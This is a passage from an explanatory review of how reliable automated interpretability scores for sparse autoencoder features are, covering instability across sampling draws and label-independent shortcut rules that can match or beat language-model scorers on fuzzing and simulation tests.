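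Researchers often use these scores to pick the most interpretable features for closer study. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the top ten features from different draws to see whether the same ones would come out on top. They divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance, so 1 means no better than chance. On Pythia, this ratio was 0.8 for simulation, 1.7 for purity, 2.1 for detection and 6.2 for fuzzing. For every score but fuzzing, two top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature on average.

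Average scores often hid this instability. Detection scores on Pythia averaged between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, although their ICC was only 0.18. Averages were also fairly stable across corpora, explainers and wordings. However, average simulation and purity scores were unstable across draws. On Pythia, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 for simulation and from 0.30 to 0.62 for purity.

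Those swings in the average simulation score are too large to come from chance affecting each feature separately, which would mostly cancel out over the 239 features and move the average by only about 0.02. Something must have shifted many features' scores together, perhaps a shared random seed that picked texts of the same ranks for every feature. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if the features keep their order, but it doesn't explain why the top-ten lists hardly overlapped.

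Small tests may explain part of the rest. The study defines simulation as a token-level score, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. If simulation was scored per text on twenty texts, a useless label would score above 0.23 or below −0.23 about a third of the time. Detection used ten activating texts and ten others, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. A low ICC can therefore mean that the features are similar and the test is too coarse to rank them.

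The researchers also found that the draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for only a few percent. A paper that tests two SAEs on one corpus with one draw therefore can't attribute a small difference in scores to the SAEs. But the exact shares depend on how different the alternatives were. The corpora ranged from encyclopedia articles to computer code, while the study compared only three types of SAE.

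The study tests only whether scores are consistent, and consistent scores can still be wrong. The experiments used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model. All the examples came from the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly, so the results don't show what would happen with examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

Some of the differences between corpora are probably real. One Pythia feature got labels about bacteria and disease when the examples came from ordinary text, and about computer viruses when they came from GitHub. Both could be correct, and a change in score between the two corpora would then reflect a fact about the feature. Differences between draws from the same corpus can't be explained this way, so van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw as a routine check. They advise against relying on a score if its ICC is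 below 0.5, or on a list of top features if its overlap is less than twice that expected by chance.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

Repeating a test can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such flaws by measuring how well a simple rule could score without using the label. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia. In these tests, the software marks strongly active tokens in each activating text and a fixed number of tokens in each non-activating one. It sets that number by counting all active tokens, including weak ones, so non-activating texts get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

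A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but the original software reproduced them exactly. A second rule, which derived the number for non-activating texts from the marks, still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Its results on a small set of Gemma features were inconclusive.

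Simulation has a similar weakness when researchers cut each text around its strongest activation. In Neuronpedia's stored examples, 91% of the activating texts peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting a high value on that token and zero everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.73 on those examples, whatever the label is.

None of this shows that the language models used these shortcuts. When Chen removed the clues in the marks, the tested model's score stayed about the same. A test of 49 features also did not show that the shortcuts change which features rank highest. Chen also cut texts at random positions so that the location of the peak gave no clue. A commercial model then reached an average correlation of 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with labels shuffled between features. By Chen's standard, a score counts as evidence about a label only if the real label scores higher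 than every rule that ignores the label, and a shuffled label does not.
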